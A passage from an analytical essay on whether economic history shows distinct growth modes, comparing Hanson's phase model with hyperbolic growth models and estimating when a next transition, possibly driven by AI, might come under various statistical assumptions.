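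The commenter suggested generating ten artificial histories from Roodman's model, which contains no phases, and fitting a mixture of exponentials to each. The commenter expected these fits to look about as good as the fit to real history. If they did, Hanson's close fit would not be evidence of separate modes. Erdil agreed that the experiment was worth doing.

He also answered that one can describe phases with fewer parameters, and sketched a model with five:

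- one parameter for the average number of doublings in a phase, with the actual numbers following an exponential distribution
- two for how much faster each new phase is than the last, with the speed-up following a lognormal distribution (one whose logarithm follows a bell curve)
- one for how much growth varies from year to year around the phase's usual rate
- one for how smoothly one phase gives way to the next

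The exponential distribution of doublings is the constant-hazard assumption, so Erdil's sketch puts the forecast inside a full model of growth, which someone could compare with Roodman's. Anyone fitting it would still have to estimate the average phase length from only two completed phases, and both the typical size and the spread of speed-ups from only two speed-ups, of about 246 and 45 times. Its five parameters are a real improvement on eight, but the sketch is not a fitted model, and Erdil admitted that designing a good one would be difficult.

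Erdil based his confidence in separate phases mostly on general history. Several social changes came with industry, including lower birth rates, the growth of cities and a move away from authoritarian government, and he thinks farming brought a similar set of changes. This argument resembles Garfinkel's and has the same weakness, which is that a hyperbolic curve also has most of its growth in the last few centuries. If rising incomes cause people to move to cities and have fewer children, those changes would happen close together on a smooth curve too.

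### When growth in Britain changed

A break in growth should show more clearly in British output than in world output. Countries industrialised at different times, which blurs any sudden change in the world figures, and Britain was among the first. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on how suddenly AI might transform the economy, presents British output as a smooth exponential curve on which the Industrial Revolution is invisible. But a smooth-looking graph is weak evidence, because on a linear scale the early values all lie close to zero and even a large change in the growth rate is hard to see.

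The growth rates are more informative. The commenter who disputed Erdil's model cited estimates in which British output grew by 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2 percent a year from then until the early twentieth century. Neither rate was steady. Growth was closer to 1 percent around 1781 and at times exceeded 3 percent later in the twentieth century.

The earlier figure, 0.6 percent a year, is hard to fit into a model with two clean phases. At that rate output doubles in about 116 years, nearly eight times as fast as in Hanson's farming mode. Some of this growth was recovery from the Black Death, but the commenter noted that growth was fast well before 1781 even when measured from one population peak to the next. Either Britain had already left the farming mode by 1476, three centuries before the usual date, or it was a farming economy growing faster than the farming mode allows.

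A smooth curve fits these averages easily. If the later period ended in 1905, output doubled about 3.1 times between the midpoints of the two periods while its growth rate more than tripled. That requires B = 0.56, almost exactly Roodman's estimate for the world, though the match is partly luck. Two constant rates with a jump in 1781 would give the same averages, but the drift within each period favours a gradual change.

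Erdil guessed that the transition began in the first half of the seventeenth century and ended around the close of the Napoleonic Wars. He had relied on a clear break in British income per head in the mid-seventeenth century. When he looked again, he saw that there was no such break in total output, and that the English Civil War might have caused the break in income per head. He accepted the figures as evidence for a smoother model and called the picture "less clear than I'd previously thought".

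Work on productivity gives more support to a break. The economists Paul Bouscasse, Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson find no productivity growth in England before about 1600 and continuing growth after that. A change from no growth to some growth is hard to explain as part of a smooth acceleration. But 1600 is more than a century before the first widely used steam engines, so a transition that began then must have been slow.

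In Thomas Philippon's model of additive growth, unlike in Hanson's or Roodman's, productivity rises by a constant amount each year. If A is productivity and b is the yearly addition, the growth rate is b/A, or b·A^(−1). This is the hyperbolic equation with B = −1, so the growth rate falls as productivity rises. Lasting acceleration can come only from increases in b, and Philippon places breaks in b near 1650, 1830 and 1930.

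If this is right, history does contain separate phases, but growth slows within each one and there are more of them than Hanson counts. Counting all three breaks and farming as transitions would give four events in 26.4 doublings, which implies a 25 percent chance of another within two doublings and a median wait of five. These would be much smaller events than the ones Hanson had in mind, and breaks in the productivity of leading economies are not necessarily breaks in world output. The model contributes to the dispute mainly by showing that a growth record can have sharp breaks without steady exponential modes between them.

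Britain may also have changed more smoothly than the world did. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* suggested that apparent jumps can arise when a small group grows faster than everyone else for a long time. World growth rises quickly once the group makes up a large part of the total, although nothing sudden has happened inside the group. A new term in Hanson's sum of exponentials has the same effect.

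### A test that could decide between them

Hanson's test on data up to 1900 is the closest his work comes to a fair predictive comparison. His sum of exponentials came closer than his CES model to the 37-fold growth of the following century, but he did not include a hyperbolic model. The industrial phase was also already under way by 1900, so the models only had to predict how it would continue, which is much easier than predicting that a new phase will begin.

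The total growth of one century is also weak evidence of the shape of the curve. With B = 0.55, a hyperbolic curve that grew by 1.6 percent a year in 1900 would rise 37-fold by 2000 as well. It would then be growing by 11 percent a year, when Hanson's series was growing by about 5 percent. With a slightly higher starting rate of 1.9 percent, the curve would reach infinity by 1996. A useful test would have to check growth decade by decade and penalise models whose predictions change so much with small differences in the data.

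The commenter under Erdil's essay proposed a better procedure. Every hundred years, both models are fitted using only earlier data, and each gives a probability distribution for growth over the next century. A model's score is the sum, over all the centuries, of the logarithm of the probability it gave to what actually happened. Confident forecasts score well if they are right but lower the total heavily if they are wrong. Adding parameters after seeing the outcome can't improve the score.

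The century in which industry took off would matter a great deal. Suppose a forecaster just before the transition knew of one completed phase and 16.4 doublings of exposure, and expected output to keep doubling every 909 years. A century would then contain only 0.11 of a doubling, and the constant-hazard model with the 1/r prior would give a 0.7 percent chance of a transition in it. The natural logarithm of that chance is −5.0, compared with −2.3 for a rival model that gave the same acceleration a 10 percent chance. To make up the difference, the constant-hazard model would need to predict better than the rival in the quieter centuries, most of which have unreliable data.

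The commenter guessed that Roodman's model would win this contest. Erdil thought that possible, but said he cared about the narrower question of how likely world product is to grow more than eightfold over a future period as long as its latest doubling took. He expected a phase model to estimate this probability better than a hyperbolic model with the same number of parameters, even if the hyperbolic model scored better overall.

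His question separates the models sharply, but mainly through the value of B. If the latest doubling took D years, a smooth hyperbolic curve grows over the next D years by a factor of

(2 − 2^B)^(−1/B)

With Roodman's 0.55 this factor is 3.1, so without a large random shock the answer is always no. With Kremer's value of 1, output reaches infinity in exactly D years, so the answer is always yes. The answer changes at about B = 0.88. The commenter had warned that the answer would be extremely sensitive to such choices, and that history contains at most one case of eightfold growth to test it on. Erdil counted two, one for each transition. Either count is too small to establish which model gives better probabilities for rare events.

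A convincing comparison would therefore use the full range of outcomes, with separate series for several regions and the most weight on the centuries since 1500. It would give both models the same allowance for errors in the data and for good or bad periods that last for decades, since wars and institutions affect growth for longer than a year. Erdil warned that a modeller could adjust the length of bad periods until the hyperbolic model matched the recent slowdown, and that this choice would strongly affect the model's forecast for the next 50 or 100 years.

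Future growth will provide some evidence that no existing model could have been fitted to. At the 3.1 percent that the IMF forecasts for 2026, world product would double by about 2049. With B = 0.55, the growth rate should have risen by 46 percent by then, to about 4.5 percent a year. Growth still close to 3 percent would count against continuous acceleration, although its defenders could reasonably blame falling birth rates, which already hold growth back under Kremer's mechanism.

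## Why the constant rate is called optimistic

Even if growth comes in separate modes, the chance of a transition may change over the course of a mode. Erdil uses a constant rate in *Phase transitions and AGI*, the Metaculus version of his essay, but adds in brackets that this "will be rather optimistic", meaning that it puts the transition too early. He doesn't explain the remark, but the rest of the essay makes his reasoning fairly easy to reconstruct.

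### From a long phase to a longer wait

The argument is that nobody knows the transition rate, and the length of the industrial phase is evidence that it is low. By Erdil's count, industry has already lasted ten doublings, more than foraging or farming did. A forecaster should therefore expect a longer wait than the 6.9 doublings implied by a fixed rate of 10 percent per doubling.

The reasoning is sound, but it doesn't need the comparison with earlier phases. Every doubling without a transition lowers the estimated rate, whether or not the phase has outlasted its predecessors. With the 1/r prior, the average rate was 12.2 percent at the end of farming. It had fallen to 9.3 percent five doublings into industry, when industry was still shorter than either earlier phase. On conventional GDP figures, industry has had seven or eight doublings and has barely outlasted farming, if at all.

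Uncertainty about the rate also explains less than half of the gap between 6.9 doublings and the unknown-rate forecast of 10.9. The rest comes from Erdil's rounding. With the virtual success that Sevilla and Erdil recommend, the gap disappears. On this argument, the fixed rate is mildly optimistic under one reasonable prior but not under another.

### A hazard that falls as a phase gets longer

The forecast moves much later if the true hazard falls during a phase, and Erdil also tried a model in which it does. He assumed that D + 1, where D is the number of doublings in a phase, follows a Pareto distribution. The chance that a phase lasts more than x doublings is then

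P(D > x) = (1 + x)^(−α)

and the hazard after x doublings is α/(1 + x). It falls by half each time 1 + x doubles, so a phase that has lasted a long time is likely to last much longer.

The unknown exponent α replaces the unknown rate. Because the logarithm of a Pareto variable follows an exponential distribution, the earlier method still works if each phase is measured by ln(1 + D). Foraging contributes ln 9.9, or 2.29; farming, ln 8.5, or 2.14; and the unfinished industrial phase, ln 11, or 2.40. The total exposure is 6.83, so the best estimate of α is 2/6.83, or 0.29. The estimated hazard is then 15 percent per doubling after a phase has lasted one doubling, but only 2.7 percent after ten.

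With the 1/α prior that Erdil uses, the chance of another x doublings without a transition is

S(x) = (6.83 / (6.83 + ln((11 + x)/11)))²

For two doublings, the logarithm is 0.167 and the chance of a transition is 4.7 percent. A constant hazard with an unknown rate gives 14 percent from the same three phases. For five doublings, the chance is 10 percent, compared with 29 percent under the constant hazard. The median wait is 175 more doublings, or 3,500 years at 20 years per doubling, compared with 10.9 doublings under the constant hazard.

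In the Pareto model, an economy becomes less likely to change the longer it has gone without changing, but the hazard within each phase can still be constant. Suppose these constant hazards vary widely between phases, following a gamma distribution with event parameter α and exposure parameter 1. The lengths of the phases then follow Erdil's Pareto formula exactly. With α at 0.29, nearly three phases in ten would have a hazard below 1 percent per doubling. A phase that has reached ten doublings is probably one with a low hazard. The constant-hazard model instead gives all phases the same rate, so the short foraging and farming phases are direct evidence against a very durable industrial phase.

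It is reasonable to think that modes differ in this way, because whatever made farming economies ready for industry need not exist in an industrial economy. The hazard could also fall within a single mode. In a passage of his 2008 essay quoted by Econlib (2008), Hanson wrote that growth tends to slow as innovators use up the easy ideas. If some of those ideas could have started a new mode, the chance of finding one would fall too. However, Hanson was explaining changes in the speed of growth, and he also described an opposing effect, that a larger economy can explore more innovations.

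The Pareto forecast depends on an arbitrary choice of unit, because Erdil adds 1 to the number of doublings. Adding 1 to the number of tenfold increases instead would give a median of 53 further doublings and a 7 percent chance of a transition within two doublings. The constant-hazard forecast is the same in either unit.

### What physical limits rule out

Erdil rejected the Pareto model because of its far tail. The number of doublings is already a logarithm of growth, so a heavy-tailed distribution of doublings implies an absurdly heavy-tailed distribution of output. He asks how confident anyone can be that 9,000 doublings are physically possible, let alone within a single phase. Growth on that scale would multiply output by a number with 2,710 digits. The Pareto model gives about a 25 percent chance that industry will last at least 9,000 doublings, whereas the constant-hazard model gives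 less than 1 in 100,000.

Even the Pareto median looks doubtful. Another 175 doublings would multiply output by about 5 × 10^52, which is more than the number of atoms in the Earth. Output can grow faster than the use of matter, since better designs make the same materials more valuable, but it is hard to imagine value per atom rising without limit.

However, growth could reach a physical limit without entering a faster mode first. Suppose at most 100 more doublings are possible. If a faster mode must begin within those 100 doublings, the Pareto forecast should count only the cases in which one does. This raises the chance of a transition within two doublings from 4.7 to 11 percent and makes the median wait 16 doublings. If growth can end at the limit without a transition, the chance stays at 4.7 percent. Erdil's objection rules out the most absurd waiting times but does not by itself support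 a forecast of 14 percent.

A better reason to prefer the constant hazard is that, with each model at its best-fitting value, it makes the observed phases 5.6 times as probable as the Pareto model does. A Pareto distribution with so low an exponent should produce many phases that end within a doubling or two and a few that last for hundreds, so lengths of 8.9 and 7.5 doublings are unlikely under it. Three observations can't settle the matter, but a forecaster who began with equal confidence in the two models would now give the Pareto model a probability of about 15 percent and put the chance of a transition within two doublings at about 12 percent.

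Erdil also tried a gamma distribution for the number of doublings, which lets the hazard either rise or fall. He reports that the forecasts were "somewhat more pessimistic" than with a constant hazard, though not by much. He gives no figures, and the result probably depends on the prior, because two completed phases are hardly enough to rule out a falling hazard.

### The possibility that industry is the last mode

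All of these models assume that a faster mode exists, whereas Hanson accepts that the economy may be approaching fundamental limits on its size or rate of growth, which would make a faster mode impossible. His forecasts apply only if the economy is not approaching such limits.

The constant-hazard calculation excludes the possibility that no transition will ever come. Its prior is spread smoothly over positive rates, with no weight on a rate of exactly zero. The forecaster therefore remains certain that a transition will come if growth continues long enough, however many doublings pass without one.

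Philosophers noticed a similar problem with Laplace's rule a century ago. As Zabell (1989) recounts, C. D. Broad considered an urn of n balls from which someone has drawn m, all of them black. With a smooth prior, the chance that every ball in the urn is black is (m + 1)/(n + 1). After ten black balls from an urn of 1,000, that chance is only 1.1 percent. With this prior, a general law becomes probable only after one has examined a large share of all the cases. The usual remedy is to give "always" and "never" their own prior probabilities. Arbital's *Laplace's Rule of Succession* suggests that Laplace should have done this for the sunrise, since a sun that always rises was especially likely even before anyone understood the physics.

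For growth modes, suppose that a forecaster at the end of the farming phase gives a 20 percent chance that industry is the last mode. If it is, ten doublings without a transition are certain. If it isn't, the two completed phases imply a (16.4/26.4)², or 38.6 percent, chance of getting that far. Bayes' rule then gives

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.386) = 0.39

so the chance that industry is the last mode rises from 20 to 39 percent. The chance of a transition within two doublings is 61 percent of the earlier 13.6 percent, or about 8 percent. The table repeats the calculation for other starting beliefs.

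| Initial chance that industry is the last mode | Chance after ten doublings | Transition within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 14% | 29% | 10.9 doublings |
| 10% | 22% | 11% | 23% | 17.8 doublings |
| 20% | 39% | 8% | 18% | 36.5 doublings |
| 30% | 53% | 6% | 14% | none |
| 50% | 72% | 4% | 8% | none |

The last two rows have no median, because a transition is more likely never to happen than to happen. This holds for anyone who started with more than about 28 percent.

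History is weak evidence for the initial probability that the third growth mode has no successor. Foraging and farming both had successors, and Laplace's rule applied to those two cases gives a 25 percent chance that the third mode has none. But nobody would be calculating growth rates today if foraging had been the last mode, so the two cases are a biased sample. Physics is a better guide, since it can at least rule out indefinite growth. The possibility of no successor seems the strongest reason to call the constant rate optimistic, because it needs no unusual distribution and even a modest initial probability cuts the near-term forecast by almost half.

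### Slowing growth since the 1960s

Vinding (2021), in *Some reasons not to expect a growth explosion*, argues that the evidence since the middle of the twentieth century makes an acceleration less likely. Economists' long-range projections generally show growth continuing to decline. Innovation appears to be slowing, and some important technologies have little room left for improvement. Electric motors and pumps, for example, already turn about 90 percent of the energy they use into work. As further evidence, he wrote that the computing power behind the largest AI training runs seemed to have stopped growing after 2018, but developers have since carried out far larger runs.

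The slowdown looks most striking when measured in doublings of output. A passage quoted in *Hyperbolic growth* notes that world output has doubled three times since 1965, while its growth rate has fallen from around 6 percent a year to about 3.5 percent. Growth was also close to 6 percent in 1955, so counting from then extends the slowdown to four doublings. Before this slowdown, growth had always been faster after three doublings, apart from rare fluctuations. The passage concludes that the highest growth rates in history may already be behind us.

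Slower growth lengthens each doubling, so a transition expected after a given number of doublings comes later. At 3.1 percent a year, 10.9 doublings take about 250 years, and at 2 percent they take about 380. Slower growth may also be evidence that industry is the last mode. If the slowdown were twice as likely in a last mode as in one with a successor, the probability that industry is the last mode would rise from the 39 percent in the example above to 56 percent, and the chance of a transition within two doublings would fall from 8 to 6 percent.

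Even a factor of two may be generous. O'Neill (2020) puts world growth at 3.3 percent a year in the 1980s and 1990s and about 3.5 percent in the 2010s, much the same as in the 2000s, so most of the decline came before 1980. Some of it reflects slower population growth, which AI Impacts expects at very high levels of development. This might matter less if machines could replace human workers. AI Impacts finds it unclear whether the long acceleration or the recent stagnation is the better guide to the future.

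Falling growth may also be normal within a phase. In Philippon's *Additive Growth* (2022), a slowdown comes before every break in productivity growth and is not evidence about whether another break will follow. Similarly, Erdil thinks earlier transitions became visible less than half a doubling time in advance. In a study, Open Philanthropy found no sign that growth is speeding up, but considered growth above 30 percent a year plausible this century because advanced AI could restore the feedback between output and new ideas.

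### Assumptions that bring the transition forward

Compared with several other models, the constant rate is pessimistic. Hanson assumed that the number of doublings in each phase is a random draw from one unchanging distribution. The past values are then samples of what the next could be, and each gives a date on which the industrial phase would end if it matched that earlier phase. His paper of May 2000 contains ten such dates:

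| What Hanson compares | Dates from economic modes | Date from brain growth |
|---|---|---|
| Doublings of world product, sum of exponentials | 1963, 2032, 2066 | 2162 |
| Doublings of world product, CES | 1976, 1996 | 2072 |
| Doublings of a mode's own term while it dominates, CES | 2067, 2075 | 2120 |

Three of the ten dates in the table have passed, and the median of the remaining seven is 2072. At 20 years per doubling, the median transition date is about 2165 with a fixed 10 percent rate and about 2244 with an unknown rate. Both are later than every date in the table, including those based on animal brains.

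Hanson's dates also varied with his model. When he announced the growth-mode results in June 1998, he put the next transition "within the next 50 years or so". That same month, in *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) used a model of the supply and demand for investment and estimated that the transition was roughly another century and a half away. In a later post on Overcoming Bias, he compared doublings again and expected it within roughly the next century. Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* draws a similar conclusion from his work, on the grounds that industry has already had about as many doublings as farming did.

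That last argument assumes that phases have a typical length, which is a stronger claim than Hanson's. One model with this assumption has the logarithms of phase lengths follow a normal distribution, with its mean and spread both estimated from foraging and farming. Those two phases differ by only 19 percent, so the estimated spread is small. Industry had about a 20 percent chance of lasting the ten doublings it already has, so a transition is overdue in this model, though not in the constant-hazard one. The chance of a transition is now 42 percent within the next two doublings and 62 percent within the next five, with a median wait of 2.9 doublings.

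Hanson also suggests that the number of chances to discover a new mode may be proportional to the size of the economy. In a phase of steady growth, each doubling would then contain twice as many chances as the last, so the hazard per doubling would also double. For a given chance per unit of output, 80 percent of transitions would fall within a range of 4.5 doublings, which is why Hanson says this version predicts a transition at roughly a predetermined scale. With a constant hazard of 0.1 per doubling, 80 percent would fall between about 1 and 23 doublings.

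This assumption fits foraging and farming well, since total output over each phase was similar, at about 1.5 and 1.2 trillion person-years of subsistence. It fits industry badly, because industry has already produced about 26 trillion, nearly ten times as much as the earlier phases combined, when output is adjusted for new goods using De Long's method. A forecaster using the model at the end of farming would have given industry less than a 1 percent chance of getting this far without a transition. Leaving out the adjustment makes modern output a quarter as large and raises that chance to about 9 percent. With or without the adjustment, the model gives roughly a 70 percent chance of a transition within the next doubling, but there is little reason to trust it after it fit industry so poorly.

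Hyperbolic models also predict an early acceleration. Roodman's median date of 2047 is about one doubling away at present growth rates. Hanson's best hyperbolic fit to his own data reached infinite output in 2004 and had an average error of 10 percent, compared with less than 2 percent for his sums and combinations of exponentials. Vinding adds that Roodman's overestimate of recent growth generally worsened between 1980 and 2019.

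A simpler way to represent a rising hazard is to make it proportional to the number of doublings a phase has lasted. The calculation is the same as for a constant hazard, except that each phase contributes the square of its length to the exposure. The total is 8.9² + 7.5² + 10², or 235. This gives a best-fitting hazard today of 17 percent per doubling and a median wait of about four doublings. The table compares this with the other assumptions, using Erdil's three phase lengths and, in the last row, the adjusted output figures.

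| Assumption | Transition within 2 doublings | Within 5 doublings | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls with the length of the phase (Pareto) | 5% | 10% | 175 doublings |
| Constant hazard, 20% initial chance that industry is the last mode | 8% | 18% | 36.5 doublings |
| Constant hazard, unknown rate | 14% | 29% | 10.9 doublings |
| Hazard rises in proportion to the length of the phase | 29% | 57% | 4.1 doublings |
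| Phases have a typical length | 42% | 62% | 2.9 doublings |
| Chances proportional to output | 93% | over 99% | 0.5 doublings |

The constant rate is therefore optimistic, as Erdil calls it, only in comparison with the first two rows. He later forecast an earlier transition than the constant-rate model does. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *AGI is still 30 years away*, he and Tamay Besiroglu expect AGI in 2045 or later, followed by explosive growth. The year 2045 is only about one doubling away, and the constant-hazard model with an unknown rate gives a 7 percent chance of a transition by then. But he drew on evidence about AI, which the baseline deliberately leaves out.

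### Whether the record shows a rising hazard

The similar lengths of foraging and farming, 8.9 and 7.5 doublings, are the only direct evidence on whether the hazard is constant. If it is constant and the same in both phases, foraging's share of their combined 16.4 doublings is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The phases are at least this similar if that share lies between 7.5/16.4 and 8.9/16.4, or between 45.7 and 54.3 percent. That range covers 8.5 percent of the possibilities, so two phases would be at least this similar about one time in twelve.

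A rising hazard makes such a match more likely, because it makes very short phases rare and ends long ones sooner. With both models at their best fit, a hazard proportional to the length of the phase so far makes the whole record, including the unfinished industrial phase, 3.4 times as probable as a constant hazard does. Taken at face value, this is a reason to expect an earlier transition than the constant rate predicts.

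The similarity in length is weak evidence, however, and it depends on uncertain population figures. One population estimate that De Long mentions for 5000 B.C. would change the lengths of foraging and farming to 11.9 and 4.5 doublings. Under a constant hazard, the lengths of two phases would be at least that close 45 percent of the time, and the advantage of the rising hazard would drop from 3.4 to 2.2. Hanson also noticed the similarity only after fitting his curves, so a test on the same two phases can't show that it is surprising.

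All four completed modes in Hanson's four-term model, including brain growth, have a fivefold spread, so the match looks even less remarkable. Four random phases with the same constant hazard would show a fivefold or smaller spread about 25 percent of the time.

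## Moving from the baseline to a forecast

A forecaster who accepts the baseline still has to add the evidence about present technology. Bayes' rule does this most simply with odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × Bayes factor

With an unknown rate, the three phase lengths give a 14 percent chance of a transition within two doublings, or odds of about 1 to 6. A median forecast of two doublings means even odds. Moving from the first to the second requires a Bayes factor of about six, which means the evidence must be about six times as likely if a transition is that near as if it is not. Erdil works through this example in his essay and says that such an early median would need "very strong evidence".

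A Bayes factor of six is not enormous, though. If a medical test detects 90 percent of cases and gives a false alarm for 15 percent of healthy people, a positive result has a Bayes factor of six, and few doctors would rely on that test alone. Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence also multiply, but two benchmark scores that rise for the same reason provide little more evidence than one score.

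The required factor grows quickly as the proposed date gets closer. From the same baseline, a median of five doublings needs a factor of only 2.4, while a median of one doubling needs 13. A median of half a doubling, or ten years, needs 26. The factor also depends on which baseline the forecaster starts from:

| Starting point | Chance within 2 doublings | Factor needed for even odds | Chance after evidence with a factor of six |
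|---|---|---|---|
| Hazard falls with the length of the phase (Pareto) | 5% | 20 | 23% |
| Only observed hundredfold accelerations count | 7% | 13 | 31% |
| 20% initial chance that industry is the last mode | 8% | 11 | 35% |
| Constant hazard, unknown rate | 14% | 6.4 | 49% |
| Erdil's rounded rate, fixed at 10% | 18% | 4.5 | 57% |
| Constant hazard, one virtual success | 20% | 4.1 | 60% |
| Hazard rises in proportion to the length of the phase | 29% | 2.4 | 71% |
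| Phases have a typical length | 42% | 1.4 | 81% |

Two people who agree completely about AI can therefore reach probabilities of 23 and 81 percent if they make different assumptions about economic history.

### Erdil's judgment of the evidence on AI

When Erdil wrote the essay, he thought the direct evidence pointed to a transition two to five doublings away. He found it hard to imagine AI transforming the economy without at least one more doubling first. He compared his view with Bio Anchors, a forecast based on how much computation it might take to train a system comparable to the human brain. Holden Karnofsky summarized that forecast as a better than 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036, 50 percent by 2055 and 80 percent by 2100.

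Erdil broadly agreed about where the evidence pointed, but he called those dates extremely optimistic because they left out the baseline. Even if the evidence fits a transition in three doublings better than any other date, a later date can still be more probable if it was much more probable to begin with.

Evidence that the transition will come after two to five doublings makes a transition within two doublings less likely. Suppose the present state of the world is six times as likely if the transition falls in that range as if it falls at any other time. The median then drops from 10.9 to 4.3 doublings, but the chance of a transition within two doublings also falls, from 14 to 8 percent. In Erdil's example, the factor of six has to favour the first two doublings over everything later instead. He judged that the evidence came "nowhere close" to that.

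He also gave a 65 percent chance that AI would cause the next transition if one came within about a hundred years. He could think of no other technology that was growing quickly and could plausibly take over the whole economy. He went no higher because the cause might be something nobody can identify yet. In 1400, industry was not growing much faster than the rest of the economy, so few people could have identified it as the cause of the next transition. With a 20-year doubling time, the baseline gives a 29 percent chance of a transition in the next century. The chance of one caused by AI is 65 percent of that, or about 19 percent.

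If some transitions have causes other than AI, evidence about AI has to be stronger to change the total probability by the same amount. Applying Erdil's 65 percent splits the 14 percent for two doublings into roughly 9 percent for AI and 5 percent for everything else. Progress in AI supports only the 9 percent, so reaching even odds would take a factor of about nine instead of six. This calculation counts some evidence twice, because the 65 percent already reflects what Erdil knew about AI.

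He didn't think the cause mattered much for the arrival of AGI. If something other than AGI made the economy grow ten times faster, AGI would probably follow soon after. He noted that atomic bombs belong to the phase the Industrial Revolution began, even though they didn't cause it.

### Whether two cases can outweigh direct evidence

A commenter replied that two past transitions provide very little evidence about the time between transitions, so the prior is weak and a large amount of evidence about AI could easily overwhelm it. Another commenter added that Hanson's predicted dates depend on details of his models, so historical patterns should not change anyone's forecast much.

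The first reply is partly right. The 95 percent interval for the rate runs from 0.9 to 21 percent per doubling. A median of two doublings would require a factor of 1.9 at the top of that range and about 54 at the bottom. But the 14 percent already averages over this range, so uncertainty about the rate does not by itself make the required factor smaller than six.

Doubts about the model can make the required factor smaller or larger. A forecaster who gives equal weight to the constant-hazard model and to the model in which phases have a typical length starts from 28 percent and needs a factor of only 2.6. Giving equal weight to the constant-hazard and Pareto models would raise the factor to nearly ten. The weak historical record is therefore a reason to be less confident in any starting figure, but not a reason to expect an earlier transition.

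The commenter has a stronger argument about the evidence itself. Good direct evidence could supply a factor as small as six. Most of the disagreement is then about how likely today's AI would be if no transition were near, and two transitions in the distant past provide little information about that.

### How much warning past transitions gave

Erdil infers from past transitions that one becomes visible less than half a doubling time in advance. With world output doubling about every 20 years, that would be less than a decade's warning. He concludes that the lack of visible acceleration should not affect the odds of a transition in the next century.

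The estimate has little support. On Hanson's CES curve, the transition to industry took 47 percent of a farming-era doubling time, but the transition to farming took only 1 percent of a foraging-era doubling time. For an economy that doubles every 20 years, these fractions give transition times of nine and a half years and eleven weeks.

Both figures measure how long a transition took, not how much notice people had. If Britain's fast growth from 1476 was an early sign of industry, it came about a third of the farming economy's doubling time before the usual date of the Industrial Revolution, but nobody was measuring national output then. Economists using modern statistics should detect an acceleration much sooner, though ordinary fluctuations would still hide a small one for several years.

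Even if Erdil's limit is too short, his conclusion mostly holds. Suppose every transition becomes visible exactly half a doubling beforehand. Seeing no sign of one now would rule out a transition in the next half-doubling, but the chance of that was only 3.7 percent. The chance within five doublings would fall from 29 to 27 percent. The chance within two doublings would fall more, from 14 to 10 percent, or to 12 percent if only half of transitions gave that much notice.

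There is also an economic reason to expect a late acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) argue in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* that the last tasks to be automated are the most valuable, because automating them removes the last bottlenecks. If machines can supply almost unlimited amounts of any task they take over, and a share f of all tasks is still not automated, then output rises by a factor of 1/f² when bottlenecks are moderately strong. Automating half of all tasks multiplies output by four, and automating 90 percent multiplies it by a hundred.

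If machines take over another 1 percent of the original tasks each year, this adds 2 percentage points to annual growth at first, 4 points after 50 years, and 30 points only after about 93 years. Most of the acceleration comes late, but the early part would be noticeable, since 2 extra points would raise world growth by more than half. The argument supports a short warning only if automation is fast or if machines are scarce and expensive in the early stages. Erdil and Besiroglu think the whole process could take at most about 30 to 40 years.

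### Explosive growth and Erdil's change of view

Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as world output at least 30 percent above its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries from a collapse. They ask whether AI able to replace human workers would cause it. Their question is narrower than Erdil's earlier one because it assumes that such AI exists.

Their main argument is that AI would turn labour into something people can build. In standard growth models, investment can increase the number of machines but not the number of workers. If AI can do the workers' jobs, investment can increase both. Let β be the percentage by which output rises when all these inputs rise by 1 percent and technology stays the same. More spending on research also improves technology, although ideas become harder to find. Using estimates for the United States, Erdil and Besiroglu put the long-run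 effect of 1 percent more research input at about 0.32 percent. Growth then accelerates if

β + 0.32 > 1

which requires β to be above 0.68. If β is 1, doubling all the inputs multiplies output by 2^1.32, or about 2.5, and the extra output can pay for still more inputs.

A second argument does not depend on improvements in technology. At the assumed hardware prices, computation equal to the central estimate for a human brain would cost about $15,000 per AI worker. The number of AI workers could then grow fast enough for explosive growth if the world saved at least 20 percent of its output. If a brain needs ten times the estimated computation, the world would have to save all of its output. Falling hardware prices would lower the required saving rate, and the cost of robots would raise it.

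The third argument is that even a single large rise in output could produce explosive growth for a while. If output rises a hundredfold in about 17 years or less, growth averages at least 30 percent a year.

They consider several serious objections: regulation could delay AI, some physical tasks could remain hard to automate, and land or energy could run short. To estimate the risk of a new bottleneck, they use the time-invariant version of Laplace's rule, measuring by how much growth has accelerated instead of by elapsed time. The growth rate has risen by about 1.5 orders of magnitude since the farming era, and one major bottleneck has appeared, the slowdown in population growth. The chance of a second bottleneck before growth speeds up another tenfold is then 1 − 1/(1 + 1/1.5), or 40 percent. They think the true chance is considerably lower, since people use only about a thousandth of the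 solar energy that reaches the Earth.

They conclude that explosive growth this century is about as likely as not if AGI arrives this century, and that estimates below 20 percent are unreasonably low. Davidson's tentative figure, also conditional on sufficiently advanced AI, was 30 percent. The baseline gives a 23 percent chance of a transition of any kind by 2100 if output keeps doubling every 20 years. Someone certain that AGI will arrive this century who accepts their even odds would be raising the baseline odds by a Bayes factor of 3.3.

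Erdil and Besiroglu also discuss a baseline argument much like Erdil's own. According to this argument, a new technology should start with a low chance of making growth accelerate, because computers, electricity and cars did not. They accept this for technologies in general but think AI is an exception, because labour is the most important input that investment cannot increase. Unlike the essay, they give the evidence about AI more weight than the baseline, but only after assuming that AGI arrives.

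Erdil's view of economic history seems to have changed too. In the discussion below the essay, he called hyperbolic growth after AGI "wishful thinking" and expected another phase of limited length. The 2023 review relies on a theory that predicts hyperbolic growth once AI can replace workers, and says the theory explains both the long acceleration and the recent slowdown in growth reasonably well.

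In a later podcast interview, he gave a figure of 30 years to AGI. If that were also the median wait for a growth transition, moving from the baseline to that median would require a Bayes factor of about nine, which is more than the six he had once thought far too high to reach.

Hanson had also moved from historical patterns to a mechanism much earlier, in a 2001 model of machine intelligence. As Erdil and Besiroglu describe it, output in the model grows by 4.3 percent a year before machines take over most jobs and by about 40 percent a year afterwards. The economy then doubles in about two years, which is much slower than the doubling time of days or weeks that he had extrapolated from past growth modes.

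### World growth in late 2026

World output shows no sign of a transition. According to Khaleej Times, the IMF forecast in October 2026 that growth would slow from 3.5 percent in 2025 to 3.1 percent in 2026 and recover to 3.4 percent in 2027. Erdil gave only about a 15 percent chance of growth above 6 percent without a new phase. He treated sustained growth above 10 percent as roughly equivalent to a transition.

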